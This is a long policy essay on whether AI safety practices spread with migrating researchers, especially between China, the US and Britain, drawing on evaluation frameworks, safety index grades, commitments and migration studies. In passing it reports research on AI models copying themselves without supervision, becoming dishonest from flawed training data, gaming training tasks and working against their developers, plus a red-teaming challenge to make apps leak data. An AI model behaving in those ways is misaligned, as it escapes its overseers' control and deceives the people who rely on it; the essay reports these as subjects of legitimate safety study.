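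About 1,250 authors in the Carnegie China sample took a first degree in China and work in the United States. Suppose that, besides Ding's proven theft, another 20 went undetected, and that all 21 thieves were in this group. A rule that shut out the whole group would exclude nearly 60 innocent researchers for every thief, and would still miss anyone who stole for an American rival or a third country.

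Those 60 would take their skills elsewhere, and some might go to China, which the rule is supposed to prevent. AInauten agrees that vetting at the top laboratories is not strict enough for the sensitivity of their work, but warns that blanket suspicion of employees with Chinese ties could speed up the return of talent to China. Critics made a similar complaint about the China Initiative, the Justice Department's earlier campaign against Chinese economic espionage. The supporters' best answer is to vet individuals according to the information they can access, as export-control practice already allows, but the senators who think vetting can never be enough have ruled that out.

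### Safety staff on the wrong side of the door

A nationality rule would also apply to the safety researchers who are supposed to use the extra time. Those who test unreleased models or study their internals need some of the most sensitive access at an AI company. A rule that exempted public research but restricted access to the strongest models would therefore affect them more than colleagues who work on products already on sale.

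Nobody has published the share of safety staff who come from China. Among leading AI researchers in the United States, a little over a third have a first degree from China. At that rate, a safety team of 30 would have about 11 such members. Some would be American citizens or green-card holders, and a rule based on citizenship might not affect them. Losing even five of the others could harm the team more than a slightly longer lead would help it, especially if they included the only person who knew how to run a particular test.

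A laboratory could clear those five individually, and one that took safety seriously would do so before it had a new model ready for them. Tenting creates a milder version of the same problem for staff of every nationality. If managers treat safety reviewers as outsiders to a secret training project, the people best placed to object to a risky method may not learn of it until the model is finished.

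## The case that movement matters less than employers, publication and state interests

Sceptics about researcher mobility think most of what matters for safety, such as whether a company lets its safety reviewers into a secret project, has nothing to do with visas or borders. Safety methods already spread abroad through papers, open code and downloadable models. Managers, customers and regulators decide whether a company uses those methods, and governments act in their own interests. AI systems also do a growing share of research, so it may matter less where human researchers live.

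### Safety methods that spread through publication

In May 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute made Inspect, its software for testing AI models, available to anyone. A tester can give a model a multi-step task, let it run code inside a sealed container, score the result and log what the model did.

By July 2025 a research institute in Shanghai was using Inspect. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from Chinese, American and European companies and seven kinds of severe risk, including self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other machines without human supervision. To compare the models' general abilities, the team ran coding, reasoning and mathematics tests on another open framework, OpenCompass. It ran the agentic tests, in which a model has to plan and use tools, on Inspect, using the software's built-in agent and a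 limit of 75 messages per run.

Thirteen of the 18 models had public weights, and the team ran ten of those on its own machines, including three of Meta's Llama models. A laboratory in Shanghai could therefore study American models with British software without its researchers needing to travel abroad.

In version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew on more published work from abroad, including an estimate by METR, an American evaluation group, that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. They also tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on a little flawed data makes a model dishonest in unrelated areas, and found that it occurred when 1 to 5 percent of the training data was flawed. The Shanghai laboratory published both versions in English, so testers in London can use its work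 just as easily.

But code is only part of what an evaluator needs. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that a team also needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to audit calls to model providers, and a lot of computing power. It calls much of this work "invisible, rarely documented, and developed from scratch by every team". Even Apollo Research, which already had its own evaluation framework, tried Inspect for three months before switching to it.

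But the institute responded by writing down the missing know-how and publishing it, and other developers have done the same. Anthropic built Petri, its open tool for auditing models, on top of Inspect. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's developers reported that the tool's absolute scores shift with the mix of starting scenarios, while comparisons between models remain informative. A newcomer can read that warning instead of learning it from a colleague.

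Anyone can copy the 75-message limit from the Shanghai report, but deciding whether a capable model needs more messages to show what it can do takes judgement that is still hard to write down. A limit that is too low makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is.

The Shanghai case also can't prove that publication was enough, because some of the team may have learned abroad how to evaluate models. Someone would have to trace their careers to find out. It is at least plausible that many learned in China, since the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's authors with known affiliations have worked only at Chinese institutions.

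Publication also depends on companies and governments continuing to permit it. When China introduced new AI export controls, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described them in October 2026 as "not the end of open weight". The Chinese and US governments could still restrict open-weight releases later.

### What companies do with the methods

A company can download safety tools without using them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests how much companies differ on safety. The non-profit gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies on the American college scale, where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Elon Musk's xAI (0.65), China's DeepSeek (0.47) and France's Mistral (0.33) failed. Two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba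 Cloud, scored slightly higher than xAI.

Anthropic and xAI recruit from much the same pool of people, but their safety grades on the index are 2 points apart, while those of xAI and DeepSeek are less than 0.2 apart. Managers' choices explain these grades better than where staff trained. The index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The grades partly measure openness, though. Five companies answered the institute's survey and four did not, and all three companies that failed were among those four. A secretive company with good internal testing would score badly.

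Managers can also change a company's safety commitments while its staff stay the same. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

More Chinese companies have signed AI safety commitments from a domestic industry body than from an international summit. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to join leading Western developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That December the AI Industry Alliance, part of the state research institute CAICT, released its own commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*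 notes that the text closely mirrors the Seoul one. The Chinese commitments call for safety teams, rigorous testing, data protection and more transparency, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, 2024).

The companies' workforces can hardly have changed much in seven months, so the change in which organisation was asking the companies to sign seems to have mattered more.

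In July 2025 CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of an expanded version, which added promises on frontier risks and international cooperation. The Chinese site Secrss reported that CAICT would follow it with disclosure and testing. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invited companies to submit models for assessment in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results.

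Official pressure worked even more directly in a consumer protection case in which the engineers' place of study was irrelevant. MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025) describes how eight platforms, including JD.com and Meituan, signed a pledge with Beijing's consumer association. A three-month investigation had just raised concerns about undisclosed AI-generated presenters and misleading marketing.

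Signing a safety commitment still doesn't ensure that a company follows it. DeepSeek signed the December 2024 commitments, and a year and a half later the index's reviewers gave it a failing grade, partly because it had published no safety framework. They wrote that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment", and said the same of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. So regulation leads Chinese companies to adopt some safety practices, and a voluntary pledge without enforcement seems to add little.

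Supporters of the other two views can answer that managers' own moves between countries may shape their decisions. If movement affects safety mainly through returnees who found companies, as Yang Zhilin did, a comparison of whole workforces would not show the effect. Managers who want a safety team also need people able to do the work, some of whom will have trained abroad.

### What governments want

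The state institute CAICT compared Chinese safety benchmarks with foreign ones and found that the testing methods overlap but the subjects differ. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. This fits the sceptics' view well, since the techniques crossed the border but the state decided what to use them for.

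China's safety standards also follow official priorities. The main cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has released a new AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the annual updates as a way for the country's internet regulator to keep its influence over AI policy.

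The United States has put its own interests ahead of a close partnership between US and British testers. In September 2026, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. The institute regained access after 17 days. The staff it had recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not prevent the interruption, though their contacts may have helped shorten it.

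The reply is that officials learn what their interests are partly from scientists. A minister can't want to prevent a model from escaping human control until someone explains that it might. The Carnegie Endowment describes the 2025 edition of TC260's framework as showing how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, 2025) credit leading Chinese AI thinkers with building the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British institute. The association hosted the Shanghai meeting where CAICT released its expanded commitments. Andrew Yao, who taught at Princeton before moving to Tsinghua, was among the guests.

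But officials also choose their advisers, and may prefer those who already agree with them. Historians of scientists' role in nuclear arms control face the same difficulty. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese officials and experts, doesn't settle the matter, because its compilers were looking for encouraging statements and a statement doesn't show who persuaded whom.

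It is also unclear from the timing whether foreign contacts influenced recent Chinese policy. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats, the kind of frontier risk that foreign tests had emphasised. Scientists with foreign contacts may have put those topics on the agenda. But the models had also become more dangerous, with Concordia AI's own monitoring a month earlier showing its risk indices rising severalfold. A regulator with no foreign-trained advisers might have reacted the same way.

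### When AI agents do the research

The sceptics' newest argument is that human researchers, wherever they live, now do less of the work themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how the company's agents perform on tasks its researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents finished without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

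OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Answers to hypothetical questions like this are imprecise, but if the true figure is even half as large, a team loses less from one refused visa than from a few weeks without its agents.

The success rates may overstate how fast the agents improved. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Results also vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The figures cover all of OpenAI's research, so the rate for safety work could differ.

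OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement, a skill that supporters of open borders say people learn by working together. If agents take over the routine work first, the remaining humans will be there mainly for their judgement, and who trained them may matter more than before. People may not keep this advantage, however. When the researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas.

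Another argument is that access to the strongest agents depends on the employer, because they run inside a few companies and are expensive to use heavily. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. An evaluation non-profit with ten staff would need $6 million a year to match that. The proposed H-1B fee of $103,265 would pay for 43 days of one researcher's agent use.

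For small organisations, paying for computing may be a bigger obstacle than visas, which supports the sceptics. But the expense also makes a job at a company that can afford it more valuable to an individual researcher, along with the visa the job requires. Someone refused entry may now lose access to the best research tools as well as contact with colleagues.

An employer can sometimes get around this by giving a remote employee, such as Kai Chen in Vancouver, the same agents as everyone else, but the government could still prevent it. According to the Future of Life Institute, restrictions like those in the June order against Anthropic's models later applied to a new OpenAI model. If officials limit a model to people inside the United States, a researcher's access will depend on where they live.

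## Whether safety norms travel with people

The narrower case for open borders is that graduates should train in places with strong safety teams. It assumes that people keep the habits they learn there and pass them on to later colleagues. No published study appears to test this assumption directly for AI safety. Economists and data scientists have studied an easier question, whether migrants spread knowledge and form new ties. The careers of China's best-known AI safety advocates and the records of its AI companies add some clues.

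### What would count as evidence

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai hires an evaluator who spent three years in London, and a year later it starts testing its models for dangerous capabilities before release. The evaluator may have persuaded colleagues to change how they work. The change could also reflect selection, because people who already care about testing are more likely to look for a job in London, and this one might have pushed for the same tests without ever leaving China. Or the laboratory's managers may have already decided to start testing, perhaps because a regulator asked, and hired someone who knew how.

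To test whether a newcomer influences a laboratory's safety norms, a researcher would have to study the colleagues who never moved. Influence is more likely if their practice changes after the newcomer arrives and practice at similar laboratories without a newcomer does not. This comparison fails if managers had already decided to change the practice, so the best test would use arrivals that depend on something unrelated to safety. The American H-1B lottery is a candidate, since chance plays a large part in which of a company's foreign recruits get a visa. A study could compare teams whose recruit won with teams whose recruit lost, although many who lose stay for a while on other permits, which would make an effect harder to detect.

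The norm is also hard to measure, because laboratories that test their models can differ greatly in how thoroughly they test them. Citations and co-authorships are much easier to count, so the best studies of migrant scientists have counted those.

### Soviet scientists in the United States

The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 came close to a natural experiment. Soviet scientists had little contact with the West, few Americans read Russian, and much Soviet research was barely known in the United States. After the borders opened, nearly 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States during the 1990s. *Immigration and Ideas* (Ganguli, 2015) found that Americans cited a Soviet-era paper more often after its author had immigrated.

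The 2012 draft of *Immigration & Ideas* describes the method in detail, though the published figures may differ slightly. Ganguli started with scientists who had published in leading Soviet and Russian journals, and dated each migrant's move by their first paper with an American address. The migrants had collected more than twice as many citations in the 1980s as the scientists who did not move to the United States, so a simple comparison would have confused the effect of moving with the quality of the people who moved.

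Ganguli therefore paired each migrant's paper with one by a scientist who had not moved. The two scientists worked in the same field and had similar careers, and their papers had received similar numbers of American citations before the move. This gave 1,224 pairs, covering 422 migrants. Ganguli left out citations by the migrants themselves and by anyone writing with a Russian co-author.

After the move, the migrant's paper received about 0.03 more American citations a year than its pair. The gap opened about two years after the author arrived and closed a few years later. The papers were old and had averaged only 1.3 American citations each before the move, so even a small effect is notable. The effect was largest in the life sciences. In mathematics the migrants' papers did slightly worse than their pairs, and in physics the effect was weak, possibly because Russian physics institutes were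 among the first to get internet access.

In a second analysis, which compared American cities, citation growth was about 20 percentage points higher for each additional migrant in a city and field. The count included citations to all the Soviet papers in the sample, not just the migrant's own, which suggests that newcomers also drew attention to the work of colleagues they had left behind. But Ganguli warns that migrants may have chosen cities where interest in Soviet work was already growing, so the matched pairs are better evidence.

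In *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge?*, Ganguli (2014) adds that the extra citations went mainly to papers that were already influential, and that Americans were also more likely to take up work they could already read in translated or international journals. Migrants seem to have drawn their new colleagues' attention to work that was already available. That could matter for AI safety, where most methods are public. For example, a newcomer who has run a dangerous-capability test might get a team to use a published tool that its members had known about and ignored.

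Researchers can cite a paper without changing how they work. In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran studied the same influx and found little evidence that it made existing American scientists more productive.

Ganguli cites what may be the closest thing to a study of norms, Kogut and Macpherson (2011), which found that economists trained in the United States influenced the economic policies of the countries they moved to. The study looks at government policy, which is closer to a change in practice than a citation is. But a government that already wants a reform may appoint economists who favour it, just as the Shanghai laboratory may have hired its evaluator after deciding to run the tests.

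### What happens to migrants' ties

Ganguli's scientists came from an unusually closed country. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied more recent migrants in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, using a catalogue of 39 million papers published between 2000 and 2022. They identified 8,179 researchers who had moved between countries exactly once and had published for at least five years both before and after the move. They matched each migrant with a researcher who had stayed in the country of origin and another who had always worked in the destination. Both matches had started publishing in the same year as the migrant and had similar output and topics.

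Before the move, the migrants collaborated mainly with people in their country of origin, as their matches there did. Afterwards those collaborations fell sharply and then levelled off, while collaborations in the new country kept rising. Collaborations barely changed for the matched researchers who had not moved. Citations hardly changed for the migrants or their matches. Most citations to the migrants' work came from third countries before and after the move, and the new country's share rose only slightly.

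The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ganguli's effect was also small and arose when Americans had no easy way to learn about Soviet research. Researchers today can find a foreign paper online within minutes, so it gains fewer readers when its author moves. AI safety resembles the recent case much more than the Soviet one. On this evidence, a move still changes whom people work with.

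Ganguli measures the spread of knowledge, and Wu and colleagues measure ties and recognition, but neither study measures norms. Co-authors probably have more chances to pick up one another's habits, but they can also divide the work and keep their own. Wu and colleagues also excluded the people most likely to absorb norms abroad. They required five years of publications before a move, which people who left home as students would rarely have, and they left out anyone who moved more than once, which rules out people who returned home.

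Returnees seem to keep their foreign ties. *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers* (Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the careers of people who had worked in India and found that those who returned from abroad had a share of foreign co-authors 32 to 40 percentage points higher than those who had never left. Part of this gap is probably due to selection, since the people who went abroad came mostly from India's best institutions, where researchers may already have had more foreign contacts.

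These studies suggest that emigrants who settle abroad gradually lose touch with colleagues at home, while those who return keep contacts in both countries. If safety norms spread through such contacts, researchers in China should have learned more from scientists who returned than from those who stayed in California.

### Where China's safety advocates trained

Several of the Chinese scientists who speak most openly about severe AI risk returned to China. The table lists eight of them, with where each earned their highest degree and the safety work they are known for.

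| Person | Highest degree | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | United States | Convenes dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | United States | Senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | United States | Chaired the body behind China's 2021 ethical norms for AI |
| Zhou Bowen, Shanghai AI Lab | United States | Heads a laboratory that tests models for severe risks |
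| Yang Yaodong, Peking University | United Kingdom | Leads research on alignment |
| Zeng Yi, Renmin University | China | Founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
| Huang Tiejun, Peking University | China | Led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and warned of AI risk |
| Zhang Bo, Tsinghua | China | Early and vocal on AI risk |

Five of the eight took a doctorate abroad, and Zhang Bo spent two years in Illinois as a visiting scholar. Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin finished their doctorates around 1990, Zhou finished in the early 2000s, and Yao left Princeton for Tsinghua in 2004. No American company was testing models for dangerous capabilities then, so these men cannot have brought that habit home, and their time abroad doesn't support the idea that norms travel.

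Returning researchers could bring back fluent English, a reputation and friends abroad, which became useful once AI safety existed as a subject. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese concern about catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2021 Xue's committee used its ethical norms to call for AI to remain under human control. The concern spread in 2023, when leading Chinese academics signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and others signed an open letter written in Oxford. In 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". On this account, researchers' moves in the 1980s and 1990s created ties, and the ideas spread through them decades later, mostly in short meetings and joint statements.

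Yang Yaodong is the best candidate for someone who learned to care about safety abroad, but his doctorate at University College London may have given him technical tools more than that concern. The Berggruen Institute's profile, *Yaodong Yang*, lists him as chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy and credits him with a leading part in alignment work on several Chinese models, including Baichuan 2. Alignment was already an established subject when he was in London, but his doctoral research was on reinforcement learning with many interacting agents. His group's best-known alignment papers date from 2023, after he had moved to Beijing and after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent everywhere.

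Zeng Yi earned his degrees in Beijing but reached much the same position. He signed the 2023 extinction statement, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risk, and led a global report on AI safety with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. He also sat with Stuart Russell of Berkeley on the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute in 2026. Zeng's career suggests that regular contact with foreign colleagues can shape a researcher's views on safety as a foreign degree might.

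The list also leans towards people who studied abroad. Organisers of international meetings invite scientists who speak English well and whom they already know, and foreign writers then describe the scientists they met there. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* deliberately picked three vocal figures who had received less attention in the West: Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Only Zhou has a foreign doctorate, compared with four of the other five people in the table. The numbers are tiny, but this is the pattern one would expect if foreign training does more to get people noticed abroad than to make them care about safety.

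The list includes only advocates, so it isn't enough to determine whether studying abroad matters. That would also require knowing how many Chinese AI professors with American doctorates have never spoken about safety, and there are certainly many.

A better sample is the 11 research groups identified in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The report counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety, and these groups had written a substantial portion of them. Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026. Researchers could trace where each group's members had studied and check whether its safety papers began to appear after a returnee joined. Eleven groups are too few for firm statistics, but the timing would be informative, especially for groups that already had a strong record in another subject.

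### What arrived and what did not

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a useful case for identifying which norms, if any, spread through foreign contact, because its founders openly modelled it on institutes in other countries. The idea gained momentum at a Beijing conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to remarks by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI risk. The association debuted in Paris in February 2025.

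Singer and colleagues found in 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association had taken on the international role of the British and American AI safety institutes, but not the testing that justified that role. They found no separate staff or budget, and the association's website was only in English. Some member organisations, such as Shanghai AI Lab, did test models for catastrophic risks, but they had started before the association existed.

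Singer and colleagues see this more favourably, as evidence that ideas about safety can spread between political systems when they suit national interests. Both readings can be right, since scientists with foreign contacts gave their concern an official platform, and the government had its own reasons for letting them, including a wish to be represented abroad.

### Chinese companies compared

Comparing companies is a more demanding test of whether safety norms travel with people than listing professors, because companies decide what happens to a model before release. The next table shows where each company's founder or chief executive earned their highest degree, the company's grade in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, and some of its safety practices.

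| Company | Leader's training | Grade | Safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | Signed the 2024 Seoul commitments; no published safety framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | Discloses more about misalignment than its Chinese peers; no published safety framework |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | No published safety framework |
| MiniMax | China | Not graded | Signed the Seoul commitments in 2025 |
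| 01.AI | United States | Not graded | Signed the Seoul commitments in 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | United States | Not graded | Limited its Kimi models' use for cyberattacks in 2026 |

The index cannot show whether founders bring norms home, because all three Chinese companies in it have leaders who trained in China. The Chinese founders with American degrees run companies that the institute did not grade. They include Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, Jiang Daxin of StepFun and Robin Li of Baidu. Jiang and Li both studied at the University at Buffalo, according to The Washington Times (2025), and Jiang also spent 16 years at Microsoft.

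The detailed grades show more clearly which norms Chinese companies have adopted. On current harms, which include safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarking, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each earned a C-, better than Meta's D-. On risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers before release, all three Chinese companies got an F. The pattern fits a country whose regulators have long policed models' public output. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from China's largest AI conference, similarly describes Chinese frontier laboratories as generally treating safety as an obligation to follow rules.

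Three Chinese companies have signed the voluntary Seoul commitments, which cover frontier risks. Two of them, Z.ai and MiniMax, have leaders who trained in China, so a Chinese company can evidently endorse an international safety norm without leaders who hold American degrees. Three companies are too few to show whether an American degree makes endorsement more likely.

Z.ai has also come closest to what leading American companies do when a model looks dangerous. In August 2026 it held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Z.ai's grade does not reflect this decision because the index's reviewers had already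 stopped collecting evidence. Two months later Concordia AI described how DeepSeek, the lowest-graded of the three, tries to stop its agents from gaming their training tasks, so a poor grade does not mean that a company does no safety work.

ByteDance, whose founder also studied in China, has reportedly turned a global data team into a top-level department for AI data and safety, led by Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility (TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026)). The company may have learned more about safety from years of answering to foreign regulators over TikTok than from any individual recruit. However, much of the department's work concerns the quality of training data, so it may do less safety work than its name suggests.

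Six companies, only three of them graded, are too few to establish causation. Even if the institute graded Moonshot next year and gave it a C, the company's foreign customers, its investors or the release of an unusually capable model could explain the grade just as well as Yang's years in Pittsburgh. The comparison does rule out the strong claim that Chinese companies adopt international safety norms only when someone trained in the West is in charge.

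Tencent may offer a clearer test of whether safety norms travel with people. KrASIA reported that Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher, joined the company as chief AI scientist. Unlike the returnees of the 1990s, he came from a company that already tested its models for dangerous capabilities. If Tencent started doing the same, researchers could examine which of his colleagues changed their practice and when. But Tencent signed China's domestic safety commitments in December 2024, before he joined, so its managers may already have been moving in that direction.

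### Secrecy and racing

People can also bring home habits that make AI less safe. A researcher who worked under OpenAI's "information tenting" has learned to keep methods from most colleagues and may find it natural to do the same elsewhere. Someone who has spent years hearing that a rival is about to win may bring that urgency to a new employer, and managers there may then cut the time for testing.

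The habits researchers bring with them depend on when they left. Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate in 2019, when the leading American laboratories still published much of their best work. His company, Moonshot, releases its models' weights, which fits the idea that he took home a culture of openness. But business strategy explains that choice at least as well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba also release weights and neither has a returnee at the top.

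Safety norms at the leading American companies have also weakened since they retreated from their pledges to pause. An employee who left one of them in 2024 could have told new colleagues that a responsible company pauses when a model nears a danger threshold, while one leaving now would have to add the condition that its rivals pause too. If more people moved from these companies, they would spread this weaker norm along with the practice of testing.

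The spread of racing probably depends less on researchers moving between countries than the spread of secrecy does. Managers in Beijing learn of a new American model the day it comes out, and American companies loosened their own pledges in response to competitors, not under the influence of new employees. Secrecy is easier to trace to individuals, since a new research chief can change what a team publishes. There is no good evidence yet that returnees have done this. Comparing Tencent's papers and model releases before and after Yao Shunyu's arrival would be a sensible way to check, although China's new export controls on AI could reduce what the company publishes regardless of who runs its research.

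## How the location of researchers shapes what they study

Researchers who move to another country join colleagues who already have views about which problems matter. AI safety has two large hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and smaller groups in Montreal, Singapore, Beijing and Shanghai. Research differs between these places, partly because of who employs the researchers and which models they can use. Nobody seems to have tracked whether AI safety researchers change topics when they move between hubs, so the evidence on location is indirect.

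### What each hub works on

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and many of the non-profits that study advanced models are across the bay in Berkeley. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compares safety research with AI ethics, gathered safety papers partly from a list of 35 labs. At least eight of those labs are in San Francisco or Berkeley, including Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Much of the research there examines how the strongest models could go wrong. Redwood, for example, is known for research on control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers.

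Researchers in London specialise in testing models and in governance. Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) are there, and Oxford and Cambridge are about an hour away by train. The AI Security Institute studies questions a government would ask, such as how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattacks. It found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

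Montreal's group owes much to Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the research institute Mila and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. The leading companies, by contrast, are moving towards more autonomous agents.

Singapore pays unusual attention to languages. In 2026 its AI Safety Institute ran a challenge in which people from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make AI apps leak data in English and in regional languages. The apps protected data inconsistently, and their multilingual safeguards were inadequate. Singapore and South Korea jointly tested AI agents on 12 everyday tasks in areas such as customer service. Some agents completed a task but mishandled data, so a test that checked only for completion would have passed them.

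In Beijing and Shanghai, universities and state-backed institutes do much of the research. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly in early 2026, Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an audit tool, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Researchers from the state institute CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a flaw and a patch.

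These hubs stand out only if "AI safety" is defined fairly narrowly. ETO's *AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition and counts about 56,000 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024. Carnegie Mellon ranks first among institutions, Tsinghua second and Berkeley sixth, and no British institution is in the top ten.

### How London became the second hub

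London had advantages before the government began discussing AI safety. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) lists strong universities, the English language, new visa options and lighter regulation than in the European Union. It adds that AI researchers often stay in the country where they earn their degree. The main weakness it identifies is that British start-ups find it harder to raise capital.

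The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it attracts top technical staff despite paying less than companies do. Access to unreleased models is probably one reason, since researchers have few other places to test them without joining the companies that make them. According to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

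Cavanaugh and Singer also credit the institute with an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people. Assurance means checking that AI systems work as claimed, and most of that work may not concern severe risks, so the figure is a poor measure of the number of safety researchers. London's universities and Google DeepMind would have attracted some of these firms even without the institute.

AI companies are expanding in London too. MoneyWeek's *London's King's Cross* reports that they leased about ten times as much office space there in April 2026 as a year earlier, and that OpenAI has taken 88,500 square feet. One month's leasing is a noisy measure, and most of the new desks will go to people who do not work on safety. Koopman (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* that the three leading American-owned laboratories are also backing a £100 million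 biosecurity laboratory in Britain. That will probably draw more researchers to a subject that British officials already consider a priority.

American policy has also contributed to London's growth by turning away people such as Zifan Wang. But the institute began hiring before the visa changes of 2025, so those changes can explain only the later part of that growth.

The institute also pays for research abroad. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for work on alignment and control, with partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. Researchers outside Britain can apply, so they can work on problems chosen in London without moving there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would prefer that the institute not become a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest resource.

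### How newcomers get in

Most newcomers who want a quick career change apply for a fellowship. The best known is MATS, which ran in Berkeley and London this autumn, from September 28 to December 4. It offered fellows a mentor, housing, meals, $5,000 a month to live on, and $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, *Apply by Jun. 7*, 2026).

The advertisement says people from a wide range of backgrounds can contribute, and it sets no nationality condition. But MATS promises immigration support only for its Berkeley office. Applications closed 16 weeks before the start date, and the organisers needed part of that time to choose the fellows, so anyone who needed a visa had perhaps two or three months to get one. An applicant whose visa was delayed could easily miss the whole ten-week programme.

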